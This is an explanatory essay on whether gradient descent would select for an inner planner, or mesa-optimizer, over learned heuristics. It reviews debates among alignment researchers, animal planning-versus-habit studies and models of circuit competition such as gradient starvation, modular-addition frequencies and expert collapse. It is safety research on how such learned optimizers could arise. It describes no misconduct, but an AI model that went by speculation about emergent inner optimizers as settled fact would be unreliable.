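The most contested premise is that training favours simple solutions. Ivan Vendrov, in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), accepts that gradient descent favours networks that are simple in some sense, but denies that it favours those with the shortest description. He thinks the idea comes from how people write software. A programmer's time costs more than a computer's, so programmers look for the shortest program that solves the problem, and if running time doesn't matter, that program is usually a search. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

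In Vendrov's view, gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours a low L2 norm instead. The L2 norm of a set of weights is the square root of the sum of their squares:

‖θ‖ = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²)

A network can have a short description and a large norm. If it contains 243 identical copies of one circuit, a program can describe it by giving the circuit once and adding "repeat 243 times", but every copy adds to the sum of squared weights.

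johnswentworth defends the link to compactness with an argument about volume. The fewer parameters a policy needs, the more are free to take any value, so the policy fills more of the space of possible networks and training is more likely to find it. Suppose each parameter that matters has to fall within a particular 1% of its range. A policy that needs 90 such parameters then fills 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as much of the space as one that needs 100. Differences of this size could easily outweigh a penalty on weights.

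Vendrov replied that if this were true, researchers should be able to compress a model such as GPT-3 into one with 10 to 100 times fewer parameters, whereas he thought they could remove only about half before performance dropped sharply. He gave no source for this figure, which dates from 2022. Lucius Bushnaq found the objection unconvincing. He argued that even freedom in half the directions of parameter space would allow an enormous region of good networks, and that the free directions don't have to line up with individual parameters that one could delete.

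Bushnaq also had preliminary math that might reconcile the two views. He reported that the region of low loss around a good solution is broader when the network computes fewer independent features and when those features are smaller. He considered this a kind of complexity measure, though he wasn't sure that it was description length, and he expected an L2 penalty to push in the same direction. Vendrov said that if the two measures did exert roughly the same pressure, it would be "definitely a crux" for him.

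Even if training favoured a general planner, a planner with few features would not necessarily consider many plans. Training would favour a network that computes few distinct things, and how many it computes depends on how it carries out the search as well as on how briefly a programmer could describe that search.

The handover condition also relies on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general rule. LawrenceC, a commenter on *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, objected that grokking set-ups differ materially from language-model training, so they do not provide a mechanism for a planner to take over in a language model. He did accept the more general point that simple solutions that generalise often exist but need many parts of a network to work together, and that both explicit penalties and the training process itself favour these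 solutions once there is enough data.

The two settings differ partly in what a planner would replace. A memorised policy grows with every example, so a planner can easily be more compact. When training mostly uses fresh examples, as it often does in language models, a planner would instead replace heuristics that each cover thousands of examples. Those heuristics are already compressed, so replacing them may save much less than the grokking results suggest.

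### Search with a fixed budget

Vendrov's main objection is that search uses resources that a better policy could have used. He illustrates this by describing training as adjusting a computation of at most 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. These limits are the same whatever the network computes, so a planner takes up weights and layers that could have provided heuristics or finer judgement.

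The number of sequences to enumerate grows quickly with the number of options at each move. Three options at each of five moves give 3⁵, or 243, sequences. Vendrov's illustrative network could handle these, with about 20 million multiplications and 400 bytes for each sequence if it did nothing else. Thirty options, roughly what a chess player has in a typical position, give 24.3 million sequences, which leaves about 200 multiplications for each. If the network spread the work evenly over its 50 steps, it would have to handle 486,000 sequences at once, with less than a quarter of a byte for each.

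Depth is a separate constraint, which extra width wouldn't ease. The position after the third move depends on the position after the second, so looking five moves ahead takes five predictions in a row. If each prediction took eight layers, a 50-layer network would have ten left for reading the board, comparing the results and choosing a move.

A conventional program avoids most of this overhead because it can loop. It stores one routine for predicting a move and runs it as often as necessary, so the routine adds to its description length only once. A plain feed-forward network has to repeat the routine in its weights. In the worst case, where the network needed a full copy of the 20,000-bit planner for each of the 243 sequences and training penalized every copy, the fixed penalty would be 4.86 million bits. The planner would then be the shorter solution only if there were at least 5,401 kinds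 of situation, up from 23. Most real designs avoid some of this repetition. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, and an image network does so at every position, so they can run some copies in parallel without extra weights.

Hubinger and colleagues' original argument already allowed for part of this. They expected a penalty on description length to favour optimizers and a penalty on running time to work against them, because a model with limited running time does better with heuristics computed in advance. They even speculated that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit for a task could be a mesa-optimizer. Vendrov applies the point to ordinary training, where no time penalty needs to be added because the architecture already fixes the number of steps.

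He concludes that training will probably produce a diffuse bundle of heuristics, or something else people lack good intuitions about. He says the argument doesn't apply to steering by feedback or to domains with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where no shortcut exists and search takes comparatively few resources.

When a commenter asked why a network couldn't learn many heuristics and use them to search more efficiently, Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree. He would not call a network very search-like if it ran five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters before acting, because whatever produced the starting point had done most of the optimizing. On that view the heuristics still dominate, although the search would have a large control share if removing those five steps ruined the output.

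### Ways to search without listing everything

johnswentworth answered Vendrov two days later with reasons why a general search might cost much less than enumeration. One is that there are general methods for finding good heuristics. The best understood is problem relaxation. The planner ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full problem. In a maze, it can ignore the walls. The shortest path is then a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line tells the planner which branches to explore first.

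A general planner would almost never save storage if it had to store 850 bits of guidance for each kind of situation. A planner that can compute this guidance only has to store the method once.

Heuristics that guide a search tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For someone with little free time, finding a gap in the calendar is a good first step in planning a holiday, a workout or a meeting. Straight-line distance helps in planning almost any road trip, whatever the destination. johnswentworth attributes this to constraints shared by problems in the same environment, such as limited money or the laws of physics. A network can therefore learn such a heuristic once and use it for many goals. It can also store solutions to recurring subproblems, which saves further computation.

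The other reply is that search is recursive. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle includes finding a route from Los Angeles to some place in between, perhaps Sacramento, which is the same type of problem. A routine that accepts any start and destination can solve both, so a network that has one doesn't need a separate routine for each subproblem. Recursion therefore favours a general planner over several specialised ones.

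Vendrov partly conceded, calling relaxation a strong argument that training would select for something like A\* despite its computational overhead, and added it to the caveats in his post. But he thought recursion helped only in recurrent networks, since each call in a feed-forward network needs new layers. He still rejected the claim that training favours short descriptions.

A network that uses relaxation has to solve the relaxed problem before it can start on the full one, which uses up some of its limited depth. It also has to decide which constraints to ignore. Leon Lang pointed out in the comments that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction unless one already has a good way of representing problems, so the method is more complex than it seems. A human knows from years of experience that the calendar matters more than the choice of shop. A network would have to learn this, and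 might well learn it as heuristics.

This exchange leaves a more modest planner than the one in the original argument, one that considers few candidates and depends heavily on learned guidance. It may require few enough resources for training to find it, but it needs many of the heuristics it was supposed to replace.

### When each side has the advantage

The variety of the task probably matters most. Hubinger and colleagues model it with a formula that measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. (These are not the bits of description length in the earlier example.) Training has P bits to spend. The task has N different instances, and each requires its own policy. Building an optimizer that can do x bits of work whenever the network runs takes f(x) bits, and the rest goes on tuning, spread across all the instances. Training then does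 best with

x\* = argmax_x [(P − f(x))/N + x]

The fraction is the tuning that each instance receives, while the optimizer can apply all x bits to any instance. Setting the derivative to zero gives f′(x) = N, so strengthening the optimizer is worthwhile until one more bit requires N bits of training.

With invented values of P = 100,000 and f(x) = 10x², the best x is N/20. For 100 instances, the optimizer should supply 5 bits per instance and tuning 997.5. For 1,000 instances, the optimizer should supply 50 and tuning 75. For 2,000 instances, the optimizer should supply 100 and tuning none. So in this model, a twentyfold increase in variety can by itself raise the optimizer's share of the bits from about 0.5% to 100%.

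The result depends on no two instances sharing a policy. One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* noted that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did well on many tasks with a single way of predicting text. If the 2,000 instances fell into 100 groups that each needed one policy, N would be 100, and nearly all the optimization would again go into tuning. Variety favours a planner only when the situations differ in ways that heuristics cannot handle. The model also treats f as fixed, although a harder environment may increase the resources the optimizer itself needs.

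Thane Ruthenis, commenting on johnswentworth's essay, pointed out that agents in the real world often face situations for which they could not have memorised even a roughly correct response. If failure is fatal, this selects directly for generality. The same may apply to a network that rarely sees the same example twice, though a network can also handle new examples by combining familiar heuristics.

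Architecture also affects the balance between planning and heuristics. Recurrence helps a planner because the network can loop without extra weights and store intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to favour optimizers by giving them more time to finish. A feed-forward network with few layers favours heuristics. A language model falls in between because it can gain steps by writing out its reasoning. If engineers build a tree search into the system, the network gains less from learning its own.

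A planner may also add fewer bits to a network that needs similar machinery for something else. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that predicts human behaviour has to reason about people's choices, and that it might reuse this machinery to make its own. The machinery for prediction would then already account for part of the 20,000 bits in the handover condition. A commenter doubted that reuse would be so easy, since being able to reason about photosynthesis does not enable a system to photosynthesise. Arithmetic is a closer comparison, and there too the parts that reason about calculations may differ from those that perform them.

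### Planning and habit in animals

In animal brains, planning and simpler responses coexist, and neither permanently replaces the other. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) aims to explain when each one determines what an animal does.

In the underlying experiments, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then go to a food tray for a pellet. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, for example by feeding the rat as many as it wants or by pairing them with illness. They give the rat access to the lever again, without delivering any food, and count the presses. A rat that plans should press less, because it foresees a pellet it no longer wants, while a rat that acts from habit should keep pressing.

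After moderate training, rats press less. After extensive training with one lever and one food, they press about as much as before. But if two actions lead to two different foods, even extensively trained rats still respond to the change. Planning also seems to keep controlling actions close to the reward, such as going to the tray, although Daw and colleagues consider that evidence weaker.

Their model has two systems that both estimate Q(s, a), the chance of an eventual reward after taking action a in state s. The planner computes it from a learned model of the task:

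Q(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

T is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the formula assumes the best available action from then on. The habit system stores a value for each action and retrieves it without computing what the action leads to. Both systems track the uncertainty of their estimates, and for each action the brain uses the estimate with the lower variance.

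The planner's estimates are less uncertain at first because it makes better use of limited experience, with each new observation immediately updating its estimates for every earlier step. With more training, the habit system's stored values become reliable too, while the planner's estimates still contain an error that grows with each step of search, because a real search has to take shortcuts. For the lever press, which is one step further from the food than the tray, the habit system's estimates eventually become more certain than the planner's. With two actions and two foods, each stored value is based on less experience, so the planner keeps its advantage. The model reproduced this pattern in simulations, but the late switch to habit depends on the error that Daw and colleagues assumed for each step.

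In the rats, planning comes first and control shifts to habit with practice, much as it would under amortisation. This is the reverse of the handover story, in which a planner replaces older responses as training continues. A network trained on a huge number of similar examples may be closer to the overtrained rat, at least on common inputs, so a planner might keep its advantage mainly on rare or complex ones.

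Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, put the cost in terms of time. In their model, the animal plans only when

VPI(s, a) > R̄τ

VPI, the value of perfect information, is the reward the animal can expect to gain from knowing the exact value of action a. That gain is zero unless the knowledge would change its choice. R̄ is the average reward per unit of time and τ is how long planning takes, so R̄τ is the reward the animal gives up while it plans. If a rat earns two pellets a minute and planning takes three seconds, it gives up 0.1 pellets each time it plans. Planning is worthwhile early on, when better information might gain the rat 0.3 pellets, but not after practice has reduced the gain to 0.02.

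Rats at a fork in a maze pause and look back and forth between the options, and they do this much less often after long training, which fits the model from Keramati and colleagues. The model also explains why planning continues when two options are about equally good, since a little more information could still change the choice. It assumes that planning gives perfect information, which Keramati and colleagues acknowledge is sometimes false. The extra time that planning takes in the model has no counterpart in a single pass through an ordinary network, whose running time is fixed. The model applies better to a system that can control how long it reasons before it answers.

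Experiments with brain damage suggest that the two systems are partly separate. Daw and colleagues report that damage to some prefrontal areas makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to the change in the food, while damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum, deeper in the brain, keeps overtrained rats sensitive to it. Each system can evidently take over when the other fails, much like the backup circuits in language models. *Hierarchical Action Control* cautions that rats in the first result may ignore the change because they retrieve what they know less accurately, not because they have reverted to habit. The review also notes that overtrained animals show the insensitivity only in tests where no food arrives.

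A more recent model challenges the idea that the planner is the compressed solution. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, trained an agent made of two identical recurrent networks. A default policy π₀ proposes an action and a control policy π can override it. Training maximizes

E_π[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

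where R is the total reward, L(π₀) is the description length of the default policy, and L(π | π₀) measures how far the control policy departs from it. The weight λ determines how much both penalties count.

In one simulation, a cue indicated which of two places the agent should go to, one of which came up more often. The complete agent followed the cue. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network, the agent always went to the more frequent place, because the default network's compressed policy was a habit that ignored the cue. In another task, which researchers use to distinguish planning from habit in humans, the control policy behaved like a planner and the default policy like a habit, but only with carefully chosen settings. Over a wider range, planning and habit were often mixed.

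This appears to contradict Hubinger and colleagues because the two arguments involve compression under different conditions. The handover condition requires the planner to match a complicated policy exactly, and an exact list of responses takes many bits. Moskovitz and colleagues penalize the default policy's errors but allow them, so it can save bits by dropping whatever rarely matters. A crude 60-bit rule that is right 95% of the time might then remain in place of a planner that needs 100 bits of routing. Since ordinary training also tolerates some errors, the planner should be compared with the best low-bit approximation of its behavior. As the rule's failures become more frequent or more serious, the planner eventually becomes worth the extra bits.

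## How gradient descent divides a network among competing circuits

A planner may not replace the heuristics even if it is the more efficient solution. Gradient descent has to reach the planner in small steps, often from a network whose heuristics already work. Circuits that contribute to the same output also affect each other's training, because once one circuit removes an error, that error no longer trains the others.

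### Two pathways to one target

The smallest model of this competition has two pathways whose contributions, A and B, add up to the network's output. The target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error:

L = ½(1 − A − B)²

Let r stand for the remaining error, 1 − A − B. Pathway A receives an input of strength 2 and pathway B an input of strength 1, perhaps because A has clearer evidence about the right answer. If each pathway has a single weight, then A = 2a and B = b. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

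da/dt = 2r and db/dt = r

Since A is twice a, it grows at the rate 4r, while B grows at the rate r. A grows four times as fast because its stronger input doubles both the weight's gradient and the weight's effect on the output. If both weights start at zero, A is always four times B. Training stops when A and B add up to 1, at A = 0.8 and B = 0.2.

In a network with several layers, a signal passes through several weights in a row. Suppose each pathway multiplies its input by two equal weights, so that A = 2a² and B = b². The gradient on each weight now contains the other weight as a factor, which gives da/dt = 2ar and db/dt = br. The contributions then grow at the rates

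dA/dt = 4a · da/dt = 8a²r = 4Ar

dB/dt = 2b · db/dt = 2b²r = 2Br

Each contribution now grows in proportion to its present size. In percentage terms A always grows twice as fast as B, so the logarithm of A rises by twice as much, and

A/A₀ = (B/B₀)²

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting values. If both start at 0.001, then A = 1,000B². Substituting this into A + B = 1 gives 1,000B² + B − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is B ≈ 0.031. The final split is about 97 to 3. The inputs are the same as before, but the second layer of weights has turned a moderate advantage into near-total control.

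The split depends on how large the two contributions are when training starts. If both start at 0.1, A ends with 73% of the output and B with 27%. If both start at one millionth, A ends with 99.9%. A head start can make up for B's weaker input. If A starts at 0.001, B ends level with it by starting at 0.022, about 22 times higher, and ends with 77% of the output by starting at 0.05. Heuristics probably form earlier than a planner, so they may often have this kind of head start.

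### What weight decay changes

Without weight decay, training stops once the error reaches zero, so a pathway that produces 3% of the output at that point keeps that share. Weight decay adds λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so the weights behind every pathway's contribution add to the loss even after the error reaches zero.

For single weights, the sum of squares is a² + b² = A²/4 + B². This penalty is quadratic, so a very small contribution adds almost nothing to it, and neither pathway disappears. The best split is still 80 to 20, with contributions of 0.784 and 0.196 when λ = 0.1.

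For products, the sum of squares is 2a² + 2b² = A + 2B. The cost is now linear in the contribution, and each unit of B costs twice as much as a unit of A, however small B is. The growth rates become

dA/dt = 2A(2r − λ)

dB/dt = 2B(r − λ)

A keeps growing until the remaining error falls to λ/2, but B grows only while the error is above λ. With λ = 0.1, A levels off at 0.95 and leaves an error of 0.05. At that error, B shrinks towards zero at a rate of 10% per unit of time, eventually leaving A as the only pathway.

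A displaces B even if B has already reached 0.9, where its own growth stops, because the remaining error of 0.1 is enough for A to grow from almost nothing. This is the simplest case of a more efficient planner replacing heuristics.

The handover can fail if the pathways have more layers. With three weights in a row, the gradient on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two. When all three are tiny, that product is far smaller than the effect of weight decay, so a new pathway shrinks before it can become useful. The pathway that formed first may then keep producing the output permanently, even if the other could do so with smaller weights. A planner that needs many parts in place before it improves anything is more like these deeper pathways, unless the network has already developed most of those parts for other purposes.

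### Inputs that only one pathway handles

So far both pathways work on every input. Now suppose that a fraction u of the inputs reaches only pathway B, while the target is still 1. The loss before weight decay is

L = (1 − u) · ½(1 − A − B)² + u · ½(1 − B)²

A cannot reduce the second term, so error remains there for B to reduce. With two weights per pathway and λ = 0.1, training settles at these values:

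| Inputs that only B handles | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.90 |

When fewer than 5% of inputs need B, errors on those inputs are too rare to justify the penalty on B's weights. Above 5%, the network keeps B, which also takes over inputs that A could have handled with a smaller weight penalty. B has the same strength on every input, so once it is strong enough to produce the answer alone on the inputs that need it, it also produces most of the answer on the others. When 50% of inputs need B, A is redundant.

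If the planner is B, this result suggests that it would expand, since handling rare situations that no heuristic covers could be enough for it to take over common ones. But the result depends on B having no gate. If the network could switch B off whenever A handles an input, A would keep the shared inputs and B would keep the rest. Such routing carries a penalty, as in the handover condition, and whether the network learns it during training probably determines whether a planner for hard cases stays limited to them.

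### Substitutes and complements

Economists call two goods substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, as with tea and coffee, and complements if it makes the other more useful, as with left and right shoes. The two pathways are substitutes because either one alone can bring A + B to 1.

A world model and a circuit that compares plans are closer to complements than to competitors. Suppose a network's output is the product mc, where m is the quality of the predictions and c is the quality of the comparison. If r is the gradient on the output, the gradient on c is mr and the gradient on m is cr. Neither part improves while the other is at zero, and for a given r, each improves faster as the other grows. So a planner would not displace a world model it depends on, or a heuristic that proposes the moves it compares.

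The weights within a pathway are also complements, so a contribution made of two weights grows in proportion to its size. Winner-take-all therefore requires the pathways to be substitutes for each other and, in this model, the weights within each pathway to be complements. When the pathways were substitutes but each had only one weight, the split was 80 to 20.

A planner and a heuristic can be substitutes on some inputs but not others. In a routine chess position, both may produce the same move, but in a complicated one, the planner may need the heuristic to narrow down the candidates. The total effect on the heuristic's weights depends on how common each kind of position is.

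### Dividing up the activations

Circuits with entirely different functions can still compete for room in the activations. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The weight vector W_i sets feature i's direction in the activations, and W_i · W_j is zero when the directions of features i and j are perpendicular. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, while two equally strong features that share one direction have ½ each. The capacities in a layer add up to at most its number of dimensions.

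At the lowest loss, extra capacity would reduce the loss at the same rate, μ, for every feature that has only part of a dimension. A feature gets a whole dimension if its rate is still above μ at full capacity, and nothing if its rate is below μ even at zero capacity. Features can share dimensions if each addition of capacity helps less than the last, but if each addition helps more, every feature gets a whole dimension or nothing.

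Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a small network that has to compute y = Σ v_i x_i² with fewer neurons than features, where v_i is the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The outcome depends on their kurtosis k, the average of x_i⁴, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. When k is above 3, the best allocation is

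C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · v_i/μ − 2/(k − 3)

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. For a feature that is either absent or present at a fixed strength, k is 1 divided by how often it appears. Suppose two features compete for one dimension and each appears on one input in 11, so k = 11. If one is twice as important as the other, they get 0.75 and 0.25 of the dimension. If it is five times as important, it gets the whole dimension. But if both appear on at least a third of inputs, k is 3 or less, and the more important one takes everything however small its advantage.

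A planner that ran on every input would use common features, which do not share dimensions well. Each would probably get a full dimension or none. However, the planner would gain nothing from having more dimensions than features, so this rule could help it keep its dimensions without making it expand. Scherlis and colleagues also assume that each feature helps independently, but half a planner may help very little. Their formula gives the best allocation, which training might not reach.

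### The race between shared and separate pathways

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) provides the most direct support for a planner shared by many tasks. It studies gated deep linear networks, in which gates switch pathways on and off for each input and everything else is linear. The network must learn to connect each of M kinds of input to each of M kinds of output, which makes M² tasks. A translation system might similarly connect any of M languages to any other. The network could use a separate pathway for each task or send all of them through one shared hidden layer.

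Let P be the number of tasks that pass through a given hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues reduce training to two equations for each pattern in the data:

τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₂B₁[S − B₂B₁²D]

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁²[S − B₂B₁²D]

B₁ is the strength of the pattern in the input and output layers, and B₂ is its strength in the hidden layer. S measures how well the input predicts the output, D measures how strongly the pattern varies in the input, and τ sets the time scale. The term in brackets is the remaining error. With M = 10, a pathway shared by all 100 tasks learns 10 times as fast in the outer layers and 100 times as fast in the hidden layer as separate pathways (P = 1) do, for the same strengths and error.

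When a shared pathway and separate pathways train together in one network, the shared pathway learns first and removes the error that the separate ones would have learned from. In simulations, the shared solution dominated reliably once the training data paired each kind of input with about 40% of the kinds of output. The network could then also handle pairs it had never trained on. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with real images, using up to 10,000 tasks they created by transforming the inputs and labels.

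By the same logic, a planner used in 100 tasks would receive gradients from all of them, while each specialised heuristic would receive them from only one. But all 100 tasks in the simulation require the same underlying mapping, so their gradients on the shared layer point in similar directions. Gradients from tasks that require different comparisons or world knowledge would partly cancel out. The result also requires small initial weights. With large ones, the network fits its training tasks using the random connections it already has, and no shared pathway forms.

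A pathway can win such a race without being shared across every context. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the analysis to networks with ordinary nonlinear units and finds that a pathway common to all contexts learns fastest. For the part of the task that differs between contexts, modules shared by two contexts outcompete modules specific to one, which stay inactive even when all the possible modules train together. A network might similarly develop several planners, each shared by a group of related tasks. Initial weights also affect specialisation. In a network of two pathways with one neuron each, *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) finds that specialisation is more likely when the faster pathway's initial weights are more unbalanced relative to the slower one's.

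These races are mostly between pathways of equal depth, but a planner usually needs more layers than a heuristic. In the two-pathway model, suppose the inputs are equally strong, but A is a single weight that starts at zero and B is two weights whose product starts at 0.001. After training, A produces 99.3% of the output. Doubling the strength of B's input raises B's share only to about 4.5%. So if a shallow heuristic and a deep planner can both remove the same error, the heuristic has a large advantage early in training.

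The shallow pathway's advantage may shrink when training uses large steps. In a valley with curvature s, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs, so each step overshoots by more than the last once s exceeds 2/η. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that the valley is more sharply curved when a shallow pathway carries the whole signal than when a deep one does. The shallow pathway captures the signal and keeps it if steps are small, but large steps make it unstable after it has captured most of the signal. Part of the signal then moves to the deeper pathways, though the shallow one still has the largest share. This analysis covers only linear networks, but it means step size could affect how much of a task a deep planner gets.

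### When the error runs out

Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability. With two possible answers, the error that drives learning is 1 minus the probability of the right one. This error is 0.5 for an untrained network that gives both answers equal probability, and about 0.007 when the right answer's logit is 5 higher than the other's. If a heuristic already produces that lead on an example, the example trains a planner about 75 times more weakly than it would have at the start.

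*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for this effect and applied it to common features that slow the learning of rare ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with a network of 500 hidden units trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line separates the groups, the network uses both coordinates and learns a curved boundary. When the points are shifted slightly so that a vertical line can just separate the groups, the network does not use the vertical coordinate, although using it would keep the boundary further from the points. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this.

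The paper then proves a version of the effect for two features. Let s₁ and s₂ be their strengths in the data and z₂* the network's response to the second feature when training is complete. If the first feature is stronger and the two overlap slightly across the training examples, then

dz₂*/ds₁² < 0

Strengthening the first feature thus makes the trained network respond less to the second, even though the second is as informative as before. The proof assumes a very wide network whose internal features hardly change during training. In the neural race, features form from small weights, which is nearly the opposite condition, so the two results support each other less than they may seem to. The proof also does not cover how a planner would form.

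A starved planner learns mainly from the inputs on which the heuristics fail. It might become good at unusual positions but have little influence in ordinary ones. An already accurate planner would starve new heuristics in the same way, so the effect favours whichever circuit removes the error first. *Gradient Starvation* proposes replacing weight decay with a penalty on the network's squared outputs, which discourages extreme confidence and leaves more error from which the network can learn other features. In the example with two groups of points, the network then used both coordinates again.

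*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) gives a more detailed theory of this order of learning for two-layer networks that start with tiny weights. At first, most neurons are dormant, meaning they have almost no effect on the output. They change slowly, each aligning with a direction that would reduce the remaining error, until one becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until they can reduce the loss no further, and the error they leave determines which dormant neuron activates next. Repeating these phases produces a loss curve shaped like a staircase, as *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) explains. If planners form in a similar way, the errors that existing heuristics leave would determine what a late planner learns to do. Active neurons can also become dormant again in this theory, so circuits that formed early can later be lost.

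### Competing frequencies in a network that adds

Researchers have observed the competition most closely in networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. With p numbers instead of 12, a network can place each number t on a circle at the angle 2πkt/p, where the frequency k determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are. Different frequencies give different circles, each of which could help compute the sum.

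In *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), Ding, Guo and colleagues trained networks with p = 59, which allows 29 different circles. Each number had an embedding, a list of 128 trainable values, which two layers of 100 neurons processed. All 29 frequencies were present in the random starting values, but only three to five usually survived training. Frequencies with a strong initial signal were more likely to survive (the correlation was 0.85), as were those with a large initial gradient. A simple classifier using both measurements from the first few steps separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy.

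Ding and colleagues modelled the competition with a linear equation for the strength x_i of each frequency:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j α_ij x_j + b_i

A negative α_ij means frequency j suppresses frequency i, and a positive one means it helps. The equation fitted the first 1,000 steps well, even with most of the coefficients set to zero. Some pairs suppressed each other and others helped each other.

Ablation shows why more than one frequency survives. With only one frequency's circle left, the trained network could not add. With two, its loss was still considerable, and with three it was close to zero. The circles were therefore complements until there were three, after which any more were substitutes. When Ding and colleagues started a network with only its strongest frequency, others grew back and it ended with four. When they started it with the two strongest, it learned to add using just those two,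 but two random ones were not enough.

Larger embeddings also let more circles survive. Without weight decay, all the circles survived and the network failed on sums it had not seen in training. Increasing the decay gradually reduced the number of survivors. In the two-pathway model, weight decay turned an uneven split between the pathways into a complete takeover by one of them. If planners and heuristics compete in this way, stronger weight decay should make takeover more likely and larger networks should make coexistence more likely. But the circles are all the same kind of mechanism, with the same depth and similar resource use, whereas planners and heuristics differ in all these respects.

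Winner-take-all can also be local. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on p = 23. They describe how frequency k grows within a single neuron early in training:

dα_k/dt ≈ 2p α_k β_k cos D_k

dβ_k/dt ≈ p α_k² cos D_k

Here α_k and β_k are the strengths of the frequency in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and D_k measures how far the two are out of phase. Doubling both strengths quadruples the growth rates, so small initial advantages grow until one frequency dominates each neuron, usually one that started strong and nearly in phase. All 11 possible frequencies still survive across the whole network, because different frequencies dominate different neurons and the errors of one group cancel those of another.

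In these equations, the winning frequency in a neuron grows faster than the others without suppressing them, and weight decay later removes what is left of them. A planner could similarly win in some neurons or layers while heuristics won in the rest. Finding one neuron or attention head that a planner controls completely would therefore be weak evidence that the planner was taking over the network.

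### When the winner is a matter of chance

Sometimes nothing about a component makes it better than its rivals. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, analyse a simplified model with three attention heads, all with equal access to three features. The contribution of head h to feature j is

c_hj = o_hj v_hj tanh(q_hj k_hj)

where o, v, q and k are four trainable weights. The loss depends only on the sum of the three heads' contributions, so an equal division would work as well as any other. Yet if the weights start small enough, gradient descent nearly always puts each feature almost entirely in one head. Each head has a one-in-three chance of winning a given feature, depending on its random initial weights. If those weights are around α in size, the losers' contributions remain around α⁴. This is the two-pathway result with four weights instead of two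 and no difference in the strength of the inputs.

The model's tasks also conflict over one feature, which should have weight a in task B and weight 0 in task A. The network cannot distinguish the tasks, so training settles on a weight of a/2, which leaves an error of a²/4 in both. With probability 4/9, the head that has this feature has won neither of the other features. In that case, removing the head reduces the error in task A to zero and quadruples the error in task B.

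Nguyen and colleagues looked for similar heads in three language models with about 3 billion parameters each. Removing up to three heads improved accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and test, by between 1.3 and 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. They do not claim that their simplified model explains these gains, because its features are ready-made and cannot interact.

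A planner shared by many tasks could be a compromise of this kind. For instance, it might weigh risk in a way that suits the average task but is wrong for some. Ablating it might then improve performance on those tasks, which would make its control share there negative. If random guessing scores close to zero on the arithmetic test, the heads removed from SmolLM3 had a control share of about −19%. Averaging over all tasks could hide that a planner helps on some and hurts on others. Heuristics can also survive alongside such a planner, because a heuristic for one task can correct an error there that the shared planner cannot.

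### Expert collapse and load balancing

Engineers can see this kind of competition directly in mixture-of-experts models, and they usually intervene. In these models, a small router chooses which blocks, called experts, process each token. An expert that is slightly better at first receives more tokens to train on and improves, so the router sends it still more. Eventually a few experts may handle nearly all the tokens while the others hardly train, which is called expert collapse.

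The feedback appears even with only two components. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a learned gate that mixes the predictions of two subcircuits. If π_a and π_b are the probabilities that they give to the correct next item, the gate's setting ϑ changes in proportion to the difference:

dϑ/dt ∝ π_a − π_b

The gate therefore shifts towards the better subcircuit, so the other receives less gradient to learn from. If the gate weighted the two predictions 0.9 and 0.1, the second subcircuit would learn from its own mistakes at a ninth of the first one's rate.

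To prevent collapse, engineers often add a load-balancing term to the loss. A common form is

L_balance = N Σ_i f_i p_i

where N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and p_i is the average probability that the router gives it. With eight equally used experts the term equals 1, and if the router sends everything to one expert with certainty it equals 8. The router then has a reason to use the weaker experts, which gives them the training they need to improve.

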